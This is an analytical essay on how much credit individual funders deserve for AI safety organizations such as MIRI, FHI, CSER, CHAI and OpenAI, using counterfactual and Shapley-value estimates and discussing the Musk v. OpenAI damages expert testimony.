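Each funder gets credit for what it would have achieved alone, plus half of what the two gain or lose by acting together, as in the earlier two-funder examples.

Open Philanthropy's counterfactual difference is $1.186 million in all three cases, so its share of the credit quadruples only because Musk becomes easier to replace.

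There is good evidence that Open Philanthropy would have funded no AI research on its own, at least in 2015. In March of that year, it ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks and put AI in the next group, considering the field too small to need a full-time specialist. Karnofsky (2015), in *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, recalls that Open Philanthropy paused its own inquiry into AI when it learned of the Puerto Rico conference, and took up FLI's program "when the opportunity arose". In hindsight, he thought it should have spent less time on the grant and more on finding a biosecurity specialist. Given these priorities, Open Philanthropy was unlikely to set up its own competition for AI researchers.

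Open Philanthropy didn't need Musk to persuade it that the subject mattered. It credited the open letter with showing that a wide range of experts took the risks seriously, and Tallinn had paid for the conference behind the letter. Musk's pledge made it hesitate, because it was unsure what opportunities would remain after a gift of $10 million. This supports the view that it would have spent $1.186 million anyway. Its 2017 review also supports that view, because it listed nine projects that Open Philanthropy might have funded directly and that probably wouldn't have happened without the program. But that judgment relied on what Open Philanthropy knew in 2017, and without a competition it might never have heard of those projects.

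Open Philanthropy could have afforded a program half the size of the 2015 one. In March 2015, it wanted to be close to making a grant of at least $5 million or a full-time hire within six months, though this could have been for any catastrophic risk, not just AI. By 2016 it was making AI a major priority. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he knew of no other private funder in the field on Musk's scale, so if anyone was going to replace Musk, it was probably Open Philanthropy.

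A replacement would probably have come at least a year late. Karnofsky described senior staff time as scarcer than money even in 2016, and Open Philanthropy made AI a higher priority only after working on FLI's program. If the delay reduced the value by a quarter, Open Philanthropy's share would be 27% instead of 33%.

Weighting the three possibilities in the table at 60%, 30% and 10% puts Open Philanthropy's share at about 13% and Musk's at about 87%. These weights are judgments, but Open Philanthropy's share would come close to a third only if a large replacement program were given much more weight.

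Two of the earlier points change Open Philanthropy's share in opposite directions. If the yearly payments would have limited Musk's money alone to $5.4 million, as in the invented example, the share rises by about four percentage points in every row. If the extra projects were worth only half as much per dollar as the others, its 8% share falls to 4.5%.

All these figures leave out the people who created FLI and ran the program. FLI's directors and volunteers did most of the work without pay. In its annual report, FLI also thanks Matt Wage, Nisan Stiennon, Sam Harris and Jacob Trefethen, whose gifts helped to pay for its other work. Suppose we count the founders, volunteers and first donors as one contributor, and assume that there would have been no program without them and that Open Philanthropy would have funded nothing without Musk. That group and Musk then get about 47% of the credit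 each, and Open Philanthropy gets 5.5%. The group's share would be large even though its costs were small. FLI spent roughly $145,000 on conferences in 2015, mainly on the one in Puerto Rico.

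## Would MIRI and the university centers have found other backers?

FLI's 2015 program had two funders and one main round of grants. MIRI has relied on donations since 2001, and its largest backer has changed several times, so the chance that someone else would have funded it differed in each period.

### Thiel's money, 2006 to 2010

MIRI was tiny before Peter Thiel began funding it. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's study of the tax filings MIRI made under its old name, shows a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in gifts from others between December 2005 and February 2006, and donors used the full offer. He joined MIRI's advisory board that February. Later in 2006 he helped start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology that MIRI ran until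 2012.

Publicity for the next offer made Thiel's role look larger than it was. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced a $400,000 matching challenge and named only Thiel as its backer. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* credits him with half of the matching funds, and the tax filings show $125,000 from him in 2007. Other people were also willing to pay. Robert Zahra gave $123,000 that year and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, which together was more than Thiel gave.

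Thiel still supplied a large share of MIRI's income. Karnofsky (2011), who interviewed MIRI's staff for GiveWell, noted that MIRI was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel gave $250,000 of that income, or between 36% and 50%.

A theft gives some idea of how losing one of Thiel's gifts would have affected MIRI. In 2009 MIRI lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget that year and nearly as much as Thiel gave in 2007. It stayed open and soon grew. But *SIAI* found that MIRI's assets would not have covered a year of spending, and losing a donor, unlike a theft, also means losing the next year's gift.

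Few other rich people were interested. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* describes an event at which Thiel tried to raise money for eight groups with very ambitious technological aims, including MIRI. Professional charity evaluators were unlikely to help either. In June 2010 GiveWell published Karnofsky's view that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion but that MIRI was not a strong opportunity for donors.

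MIRI's leaders disagreed about whether its recent improvements had depended on more funding. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, wrote that the improvements in its management could not have happened without more money than it had in earlier years. Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since November 2011, doubted this. He replied that many of the changes had cost very little and that others had cost less than projects MIRI had already chosen to pay for.

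Yudkowsky then explained that he meant donors had allowed MIRI to "hang on long enough to hire Luke" Muehlhauser, and to keep paying him before anyone knew he would become director, not that a lack of money had caused MIRI's troubles. This is probably the best case for the early donors, who gave a badly run organization time that turned out to be useful.

### When Tallinn could have taken over

Jaan Tallinn was giving to MIRI by the end of 2010, when he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations. MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had first spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone who could rebut MIRI's ideas, and had found nobody.

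From then on, Thiel's money was much easier to replace. Without his $250,000, MIRI's income would have been $250,000 to $450,000, or $50,000 to $250,000 less than it was spending. The new match brought in $250,000 if donors used all of it, although MIRI's income figure may already include some of that. Tallinn could also have given far more than he did. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a record of their conversation that May, he said that MIRI seemed to have enough funding for its current work. MIRI's staff had told Karnofsky in February that they had no immediate plans for more money.

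None of this shows that Thiel's gifts of 2006 and 2007 were replaceable. In the same conversation, Tallinn recalled that MIRI was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. If MIRI had closed in 2007, Tallinn, the most likely alternative backer, might never have heard of it.

Thiel's support ended in about 2015, with little effect on MIRI's finances. MIRI's income in 2015 was $1.6 million, and it expected $1.6 million to $2 million in 2016, excluding any money from Open Philanthropy. One reason was that it had new donors. In early 2014 Jed McCaleb, who created the cryptocurrency company Ripple, gave tokens worth $500,000, as much as MIRI had spent in a year when Thiel was its main backer.

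### The 2012 review

In May 2012, Karnofsky explained at length why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI. He had three main objections to its case:

- Even an AI that experts had carefully designed to be "Friendly" would probably turn out to be disastrous.
- MIRI had neglected a safer kind of AI that works like a map program, suggesting plans without carrying them out.
- MIRI's work would matter only in a very specific future, which he thought unlikely.

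He also criticized MIRI's management, pointed to the theft, and found its endorsements unimpressive for an organization making such large claims. He concluded that withholding money from MIRI would probably serve its mission better than giving it. He did not oppose all funding, since he thought the case for some was stronger than the case for as much as MIRI already had.

This refusal is strong evidence about whether MIRI's donors could have been replaced, because Karnofsky objected to the quality of the work and gave no sign that he would have stepped in if another donor had left. He later ran Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest grantmaker. Open Philanthropy was therefore not a possible replacement for Thiel or Tallinn in 2012, and it gave MIRI nothing until 2016.

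The review also affects W, the value of what a replacement funder would have done with its money instead. Karnofsky suggested that donors worried about human extinction could put their money in a fund and wait for better organizations. Several organizations opened over the next four years, so waiting might have done a lot of good. He also thought MIRI's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would increase the danger. If he was right, MIRI's early funders have little or no credit to divide, and possibly some blame.

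Karnofsky doubted that Thiel shared MIRI's views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Karnofsky thought Thiel might be paying for the Summit or for wider interest in ambitious technology. That would make Thiel somewhat easier to replace, because Silicon Valley in 2006 had many more technology enthusiasts than people worried about AI.

Not all existing donors took the advice. *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012) shows that MIRI had raised $70,000 toward a $150,000 goal partway through its next fundraiser. One commenter there was reasonably impressed by how MIRI had responded to the criticism.

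### Open Philanthropy's four grants

Open Philanthropy made four general support grants to MIRI. The table lists them alongside MIRI's year-end fundraisers, which brought in only part of MIRI's income from other sources.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's grant | MIRI's year-end fundraiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Not listed |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $2.5 million |
| 2018 | None | $951,817 |
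| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | $601,120 |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | None held |

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It asked its technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent papers, and one staff member spent about 100 hours studying the research plans. The reviews left Open Philanthropy with strong reservations, so it gave $500,000 instead.

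The unpaid part of that larger grant is a useful test of whether other donors would replace a missing gift. The gap was $1 million in the first year. In 2017 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI $1.01 million, and Vitalik Buterin gave $763,970 in the December fundraiser. Other donors therefore supplied the missing amount, perhaps a year late. But they gave during a cryptocurrency boom, and might have given less in a worse year.

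Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support in recognition of its early work on giving AI the right values, which MIRI had been writing about since 2001. Part of the 2016 grant therefore rewarded work that earlier donors had paid for, but MIRI's list of contributors counts that money only toward Open Philanthropy's total, not toward those of earlier donors such as Thiel.

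A funder's refusal, even a carefully argued one, may not reliably predict what it will do a year later. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that it would probably stop funding MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research, but it increased its support after just over a year. It said the main reason was a very positive review of one MIRI paper by an outside machine learning researcher. By then it had also made other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

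Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant gave MIRI $1.25 million a year, half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to use, on condition that other supporters gave the other half. The December fundraiser alone raised twice the amount required from them for the first year. MIRI reported that Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if MIRI could use the money well and find more outside support. The other donors can claim some credit for the grant because it depended on their support, but their gifts beyond the required half could at most encourage Open Philanthropy to give more later.

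Over the next two years, the year-end fundraiser's total fell by 76%. MIRI suggested several reasons, including lower cryptocurrency prices, changes in American tax law and its new policy of keeping most research private. It also thought that some donors now expected an extra dollar to do less good. If so, Open Philanthropy's money was partly displacing theirs, but with so many possible explanations we can't say how much.

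Open Philanthropy reports that a committee set the size of the 2019 grant by combining its members' judgments, and the same committee set the size of the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy expected the 2020 grant to supply $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget, so its limit of one half had evidently become flexible. MIRI would still have needed roughly $2.9 million a year from others.

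### The donor who never paid

The 2020 grant includes the clearest case in MIRI's history of one funder's money replacing another's. In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) announced that Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, would give Open Philanthropy about $5 million a year at first for work on the long-term future. When MIRI announced the $7.7 million grant, it attributed $1.46 million, or 19%, to Delo.

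Delo later faced legal charges, and Open Philanthropy ended the partnership. MIRI added a note that its grant would stay the same size because "other funders" had provided the money. Open Philanthropy explains that it never received any money from Delo and that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid for everything, so the note is not evidence that a new funder replaced Delo.

The accounts were never fully updated. Open Philanthropy lists the full $7,703,750, while Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, lists $6,243,750. The difference is exactly Delo's $1.46 million. Anyone adding up the couple's gifts from the foundation's page would therefore give them too little credit.

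For Delo's part of the grant, a replacement was certain (p = 1) and MIRI lost nothing (d = 0). An established grantmaker in 2020 could absorb the loss of one contributor. But Open Philanthropy had already promised the money, and breaking the promise would have damaged its reputation. If Delo had never come forward, the committee might have given MIRI $7.7 million anyway or only $6.2 million.

The case also doesn't show who would have replaced Open Philanthropy itself, and we can't infer from it whether MIRI would have found other backers in 2005. The $1.46 million was about 45 times MIRI's entire balance at the end of 2004, and there was then no grantmaker with a larger budget to step in if Thiel hadn't given.

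A second disappointment came in 2020, when MIRI received only $300,000 of the $600,000 it expected from BERI, the charity that had regranted much of Tallinn's money. Soon afterwards, SFF recommended $340,000 for MIRI in its first round of the year, including $280,000 from Tallinn and $40,000 from McCaleb. New funders had apparently covered the whole shortfall. But this case differs from the first because most of BERI's grants were probably Tallinn's money too, so he may only have changed the route by which he gave.

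### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

In May 2021, MIRI announced the anonymous gift of $15.6 million and a surprise donation from Buterin worth $4.4 million. Together they came to about $20 million, more than Open Philanthropy's total on MIRI's list.

These gifts may have replaced Open Philanthropy's funding as well as added to it. Open Philanthropy's four general grants make up $14.6 million of the $15.9 million on MIRI's list, so it can't have given much general support after 2020. It may have stopped because MIRI now had plenty of money, or because MIRI had reported in December 2020 that its newer research was going slowly and that it needed to change course.

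MIRI also did not look very hard for other backers. It held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. When it held another, 195 of its roughly 350 donors were new, and they gave 38% of the $1.8 million that individuals contributed. Some of the new donors might have given earlier if MIRI had asked.

Cryptocurrency donors are also poor replacements for one another, because in a slump both the donor and the replacement would probably stop giving. MIRI (2026) noted that these donors had been generous in boom years and that falling prices may have reduced gifts in late 2025. Another rich cryptocurrency holder could perhaps have taken Buterin's place in May 2021, when prices were high.

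### Replaceability by period

We put rough numbers into the earlier formula for the difference a gift makes, (1 − p)V + p(dV + W). We set V, the value of the work the gift paid for, at 100 in every row. The fifth column shows how much of that work MIRI would have lost without the gift, and the last column adds the value of the money the gift freed for use elsewhere.

| Gift | p | d | W | Loss to MIRI | Total difference |
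|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel, 2006–2009 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10 | 84 | 88 |
| Thiel, 2011 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 36 | 68 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 70 | 80 |
| Delo, 2020, if he had paid | 1.0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Cryptocurrency donors, 2021 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60 | 52 | 88 |

All the inputs are judgments except Delo's p and d. W is highest where most of the freed money would have been Open Philanthropy's, because Open Philanthropy would have spent it on other projects it had examined. Tallinn, who soon helped start two other safety organizations, was the likely replacement for Thiel in 2011.

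The estimate for Thiel's early gifts is not very sensitive to p. Doubling p to 0.8 lowers the loss to MIRI only from 84 to 68, because any replacement would probably have come years late.

The loss to MIRI varies from 0 to 84, while the total difference varies only from 60 to 88. Replaceability therefore affects how much credit for MIRI a donor can claim far more than how much good the donor did. Delo's money would have added nothing to MIRI, but it would have left Open Philanthropy with $1.46 million to spend on something else.

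The table treats every gift as equally valuable, which may give the 2021 donors too much credit. MIRI was rethinking its research at the time, and the anonymous donor's terms spread the money over five years, so an extra dollar may have achieved much less than it did in 2007.

### Why Thiel's share could be large or small

Thiel's $1.6 million is less than 3% of the roughly $59 million in large gifts to MIRI identified earlier. His share of the credit could be many times higher, because later donors could not have helped MIRI if it had already closed.

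Thiel's share of the credit depends on whether MIRI would have survived without him. Suppose his money added work worth 20 units and the later funders' money added work worth 80, with MIRI's other early donors taken as given and the later funders counted as one contributor. If MIRI would have closed without Thiel, the later funders could have achieved nothing there without him. His Shapley value is then 60, the average of the 20 units he adds if he joins first and the 100 he adds if he joins second. If MIRI would have survived without him, he adds 20 in either order, so his Shapley value is 20.

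Each 10-point increase in the percentage chance of closure therefore adds four points to Thiel's share. A chance above 50% is hard to defend, because MIRI had survived for five years without him and other people gave more than he did in 2007. On these assumptions, his share is between 20% and 40%.

Thiel's share could also be much smaller. Yudkowsky's salary was about $80,000 in 2011, less than a sixth of MIRI's spending, and his essays of 2006 to 2009 were among its most influential work. Zahra, Cartmell and a few others could have paid for him to write. If MIRI would have survived without Thiel's money, and the money added 5 of the 100 units, his share is 5%.

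MIRI's closure might not have ended the work either. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) already existed and could have taken on some of MIRI's people or attracted some of its later donors. Even if MIRI would certainly have closed, Thiel's share moves closer to 20% with each of the 80 units that would have gone to another organization.

### Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley

Professors at university centers can apply to research councils and foundations that have no particular interest in AI safety. Such funding was mostly unavailable to MIRI. Open Philanthropy observed in 2016 that MIRI was outside mainstream academia and was likely to get less funding from traditional sources than most other research Open Philanthropy could support.

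FHI began with money from James Martin, who was not part of the small group that later funded AI safety. His 2005 gift to Oxford paid for much more than FHI. If he had given nothing, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy could not have filled the gap for at least five years. Other outside funders might have filled it sooner, since FHI later received money from the insurer Amlin, the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research.

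Such funders usually pay for a particular project, though, and an insurer has its own reasons for studying risk. FHI might have survived on their money but done less work on AI. For anyone who cares mainly about AI safety, that would be a loss even if FHI's total income stayed the same.

The technology donors became important to FHI in 2015, when it shared a $1.5 million award from the FLI program with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make FHI the largest institute of its kind. If FHI and CSER each list the full amount, it will be counted twice. FHI's list of its largest funders also names both Musk and FLI, although most of FLI's grant money came from Musk.

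CSER's first backers were closely connected. Tallinn co-founded the center in 2012 and gave it seed money, and foundations contributed later. CSER (2015) described Musk as its adviser when it welcomed his $10 million for research grants. That pledge followed a conference that Tallinn had paid for and CSER had helped to organize, and CSER then shared the grant program's largest award. These connections make Musk's money weak evidence of what CSER could have raised without Tallinn, though they don't suggest favoritism, because academic reviewers judged the applications.

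The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy and smaller sums from others. Stuart Russell was already a Berkeley professor and had co-written the standard AI textbook, so without the center he would have kept his job and could have run a smaller group on ordinary research grants. Suppose that group would have produced 30 of the center's 100 units, and Open Philanthropy's grant paid for the other 70. If p is 0.5, d is 0.25 and W is 20, the grant made a difference of 35 + 0.5 × (17.5 + 20), or about 54.

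Open Philanthropy gave CHAI eleven times as much as it gave MIRI that year, although the CHAI grant covered a longer period. If it had considered only whether other funders could replace it, it would have favored MIRI, which had fewer potential backers. It gave more to CHAI because it thought more highly of CHAI's kind of research.

### What the Leverhulme money shows

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust announced £10 million for a new Cambridge center on the future of intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. This was far more than the FLI award that CSER and FHI had shared that summer. A mainstream foundation was willing to pay for academic work on the long-term effects of AI.

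But Leverhulme's money came three years after CSER opened and eleven months after Musk's pledge. Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, led the new center, so Leverhulme was backing people whom Tallinn's seed money had already helped bring together. The grant makes it look likely that CSER could have found other funders in 2016, but it is much weaker evidence about 2012.

The early backers helped make the subject respectable, but so did Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a bestseller published in 2014, and rapid progress in AI. If the book and that progress would have persuaded Leverhulme to fund the Cambridge work anyway, the work would exist without Tallinn's money but would have started three or four years later.

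The arithmetic used for Thiel applies here too. If Tallinn's money produced 20 units of the Cambridge work and later foundations added 80, he gets 60% of the credit if the foundations came only because of CSER and 20% if they would have come regardless. If the two cases are equally likely, he gets 40%.

Leverhulme's records of competing bids would be better evidence of which is right than the date of its grant, which can't settle the question. If universities with no privately funded center submitted strong proposals on the same subject, then Leverhulme could have found somewhere to spend the money without Tallinn's help.

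## How much of OpenAI can be credited to Musk?

Credit for OpenAI is the hardest to divide, because it became enormously valuable and people disagree about whether it made the world safer. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a September 2017 call in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested describing the mission as minimizing existential risk by building "friendly AGI". MIRI had been using similar language for years.

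### What the donors promised and paid

The founders announced $1 billion in commitments from nine backers, including Musk, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk argued by email that this would sound hopeless. He proposed announcing $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

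Under that promise, a dollar from anyone else would only save Musk a dollar, so a backer who knew about it had little reason to hurry. Two years later, many backers still hadn't paid. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that people named on the website had contributed nothing, and that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions".

The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so Musk gave less than a third. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* puts his contributions at about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, which would make his share just under 30%. According to The Verge Today's *After I received these reassurances* (2026), Musk testified that he gave $5 million a quarter and paid $3 million a year in rent for OpenAI's main office, possibly until 2020.

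Some of the money is hard to trace. *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in* (2023) reports that the Musk Foundation gave $18.7 million in 2017 and 2018 to a donor-advised fund at Fidelity, which holds donors' money and makes grants in its own name. The fund gave OpenAI $7.8 million between 2018 and 2020, but it has many donors, so we can't tell whether any of that money was Musk's. The $7.8 million would have covered about two and a half years of OpenAI's office rent, though that may be a coincidence.

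On Open Philanthropy's recommendation, Good Ventures gave OpenAI a $30 million grant, announced in 2017. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* reports a $20 million gift from Newell, who runs the video game company Valve.

Other promised donations never arrived. In a 2015 email quoted in Sherwood News' *OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars*, Brockman told a prospective donor that he would give $100,000 himself. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, he confirmed that he had given nothing and held a stake worth roughly $30 billion. Dividing credit by donations would give Brockman none, although he helped start OpenAI and became its president.

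### What happened when Musk stopped paying

In 2017 the founders concluded that building AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, and they and Musk discussed creating a for-profit company to raise the money. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. During these talks he suspended his quarterly gifts. AIChief's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations* quotes an email in which Musk's aide Jared Birchall explained that the money would stop until the founders "came to terms on the right path moving forward".

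Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and operating costs. Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring" and had very little cash left (The Verge Today, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, 2026). OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million. The major donors were Hoffman's foundation, Newell, Good Ventures, Amazon Web Services, Fidelity's charitable fund and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. OpenAI (2018) also welcomed two of MIRI's donors, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb.

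How much of Musk's money these donors replaced depends on what they would have given if he had continued. At his earlier rate, he would have given $20 million in 2018. If they would have given only $30 million alongside him, they replaced all of his money, because OpenAI would have had $50 million either way. If they would still have given $50 million, they replaced none of it.

The truth is probably somewhere between these. Reid Hoffman gave emergency money in direct response to the suspension. But Musk mentioned in November 2017 that Dustin Moskovitz had already donated, so Good Ventures' support was probably not a response. Some of the money from Fidelity's fund may have been Musk's own.

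Reid Hoffman's help may also have been difficult to replace. In a 2022 message quoted in TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), Altman wrote that Hoffman "supported us in a moment where no one else would". If that was literally true, OpenAI's chance of replacing Musk's money in late 2017 was roughly the chance that Hoffman would agree to help.

The 2018 fundraising is also a poor test of how much OpenAI would have raised without Musk's name. Musk remained co-chairman until February 2018 and, according to Brockman's notes, offered to let OpenAI recruit donors who only wanted access to him. In mid-January he congratulated the founders on a successful fundraise, so some of that year's donors had probably committed before he left. According to Altman, Musk's departure raised questions about whether OpenAI could raise money without him (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About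 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

Missing the 2018 target may have hurt OpenAI less than one would expect from the figures. In his notes, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million that year, but added that more money would not have sped up the work at that point. Musk's $20 million would have closed only about two-fifths of the gap between the target and what OpenAI raised, and it was tiny compared with the billions a year the founders expected to need. OpenAI would therefore probably have created its for-profit arm, announced in March 2019, even if Musk had kept giving.

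### Wazzan's estimate of 50 to 75 percent

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in August 2024, arguing that they had broken promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, for helping them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI's attempt to exclude Musk's damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026) summarizes his argument that he deserves a large share of the credit because he was the biggest early funder, lent OpenAI his name and recruited leading scientists.

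Musk's damages expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50% to 75% of the nonprofit's value to Musk. Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines* explains that Wazzan multiplied the value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's stake in it, then by Musk's share of the credit. If the company is worth $500 billion and the nonprofit owns 26.2% of it, the nonprofit's stake is worth $131 billion, and Musk's share at 50% is $65.5 billion.

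That matches the bottom of the range in BTW Media's *Judge questions Musk's $134bn OpenAI damages claim*. The top, $109.4 billion, is 75% of about $146 billion, so it must also be based on a higher value for the nonprofit's stake. Wazzan added $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion for Microsoft's gains.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists four factors behind the percentage:

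- Musk's share of the money that donors gave before he left in 2018.
- His stake in a draft ownership table for a for-profit company, drawn up in 2017.
- His stake in xAI, the AI company he started in 2023.
- His non-monetary help.

The first factor depends heavily on the cutoff date. Musk supplied about 70% of the cash by late 2017, if his own figure was right, but less than a third of all the donations OpenAI eventually received. Wazzan argued that early gifts mattered more because they were seed funding. This is reasonable if nobody else would have provided the seed money. But OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) objects that Wazzan cited no evidence for the claim and couldn't say when OpenAI had become established.

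The draft ownership table is weaker evidence. It assumed that Musk would invest $100 million in the new company, which never happened, and it gave the other founders smaller stakes because they would put in less. Musk replied that the table also assumed future investments by the others. But that means the table reflected a negotiation over future money, so it can't show how the founders valued what Musk had already given.

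Musk's ownership stake in xAI has little to do with what he contributed to OpenAI. Wazzan's report listed Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest. At his deposition, Wazzan couldn't say how much Musk had invested in xAI or whether he had an executive role there.

Non-monetary help deserves some credit, but Wazzan never separated it from the money or explained how much weight each factor had. He credited Musk with recruiting Sutskever and another researcher, Durk Kingma, but he didn't estimate the value of either person's work and didn't know who Kingma was when asked.

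The most serious problem is that Wazzan calculated a share only for Musk. He testified that "the other guys would reside in the piece that's left over". Yet he had no complete list of those people and hadn't valued the contributions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors or the employees. Briefly's *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI complained in its motion that he gave the scientists who developed ChatGPT zero percent.

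That complaint is partly unfair, because Wazzan applied Musk's percentage only to the nonprofit's stake and to 26.2% of Microsoft's, leaving most of the company to its investors and employees. But the nonprofit's stake is so valuable largely because of what those investors and employees did, and crediting them only with their own stakes leaves that out.

### What the court decided

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was skeptical of Wazzan's evidence but allowed it. The Information reported that at a hearing in March 2026, she said he was "pulling these numbers out of the air" and that she did not find him very convincing. When Musk's lawyer mentioned the 50% to 75% estimate, she added "or 2%".

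In a written order on March 25, she rejected OpenAI's request to exclude the estimate. She wrote that she did not have to agree with the method, only to decide whether it was too unreliable to be heard. She noted that startups are hard to value, that the facts were unusual, and that Wazzan had explained why he chose each factor. In her view, complaints that he had picked convenient factors affected the weight of his testimony but did not justify excluding it. She also rejected the argument that he had failed to compare Musk's contributions with other people's.

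By April, Musk had said he would not seek a remedy that benefited him personally, and that any money should go to OpenAI's charitable arm. The judge reserved Wazzan's evidence for a second phase of the trial, on remedies, which never reached a decision. On May 18, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims.

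So no court decided whether Wazzan's percentage was right. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). To revive these claims, he would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late, so winning the appeal would not by itself establish his share.

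### What the other methods give

If we divide credit for OpenAI in proportion to donations, Musk gets just under 30%. To calculate his counterfactual difference or Shapley value, we have to estimate what OpenAI would have become without his money, name, and recruiting.

In the table, we set the value of what OpenAI became at 100 units and assume that Musk would have produced 10 of them if no other donor had helped. Each row uses a different assumption about what the other donors could have produced without him. The last three columns give Musk's Shapley value. The first of these counts only the donors. The second adds the founding team as one contributor, without whom nothing would have happened. The third also adds Microsoft and the other later investors as one contributor, without whom OpenAI would have been worth a tenth as much.

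| Value without Musk | Counterfactual difference | Donors only | With founding team | With later investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55 | 35 | 27 |
| 60 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 11 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.5 |

Only one of these Shapley values falls within Wazzan's range of 50% to 75%. If the other donors could have achieved nothing without Musk, his Shapley value among donors is 50% plus half the percentage of OpenAI's value that he would have produced without them. Wazzan's range therefore fits this case if Musk would have produced at most half of OpenAI's value without the other donors. It also requires giving no credit to the founding team or Microsoft.

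The evidence doesn't clearly show that Musk was indispensable to OpenAI. Altman and Brockman had already planned a $100 million nonprofit, and other wealthy people were willing to be named as backers. In 2018, other donors gave more than twice what Musk's quarterly gifts would have totaled. But without Musk's name, OpenAI might have had trouble attracting Sutskever or early donors, and a later or smaller start could have left it far behind Google.

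If we weight the three rows at 30%, 50% and 20%, Musk's Shapley value is 31 when credit is divided among donors only, 19 when the founding team is included, and 14 when later investors are included as well. These weights are judgments, but even if we were certain that OpenAI would never have opened without Musk, his value with the founding team included would rise only to 35.

With the same weights, Musk's counterfactual difference is 52, which does fall within Wazzan's range. But it can't justify an award of half the nonprofit's value, because Altman and Sutskever could make similar claims and counterfactual differences don't have to add up to the whole.

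### Who shares the blame if OpenAI did harm

Wazzan divided the market value of a stake in a company, which can be high even if the company makes the world more dangerous. OpenAI's effect on safety depends partly on whether it sped up a race to build powerful AI. If it did, and the race left too little time to make the technology safe, its contributors share the blame the same way they would share the credit.

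The case against OpenAI is that it added a major competitor to a field in which Google was far ahead. Several people connected with it then started competitors, including Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection, and Musk, who founded xAI. Internal messages also show that competitive pressure affected releases. In one, the writer objected to a plan to rush out a system within a couple of weeks because Stability was reportedly about to give away a similar model.

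OpenAI's defenders can reply that the race would have happened anyway. Google was already pursuing AGI, and Musk himself wanted a competitor to it. Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI and one of Musk's expert witnesses, argued that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks. The stronger those incentives are, the less difference OpenAI made to the race by joining it.

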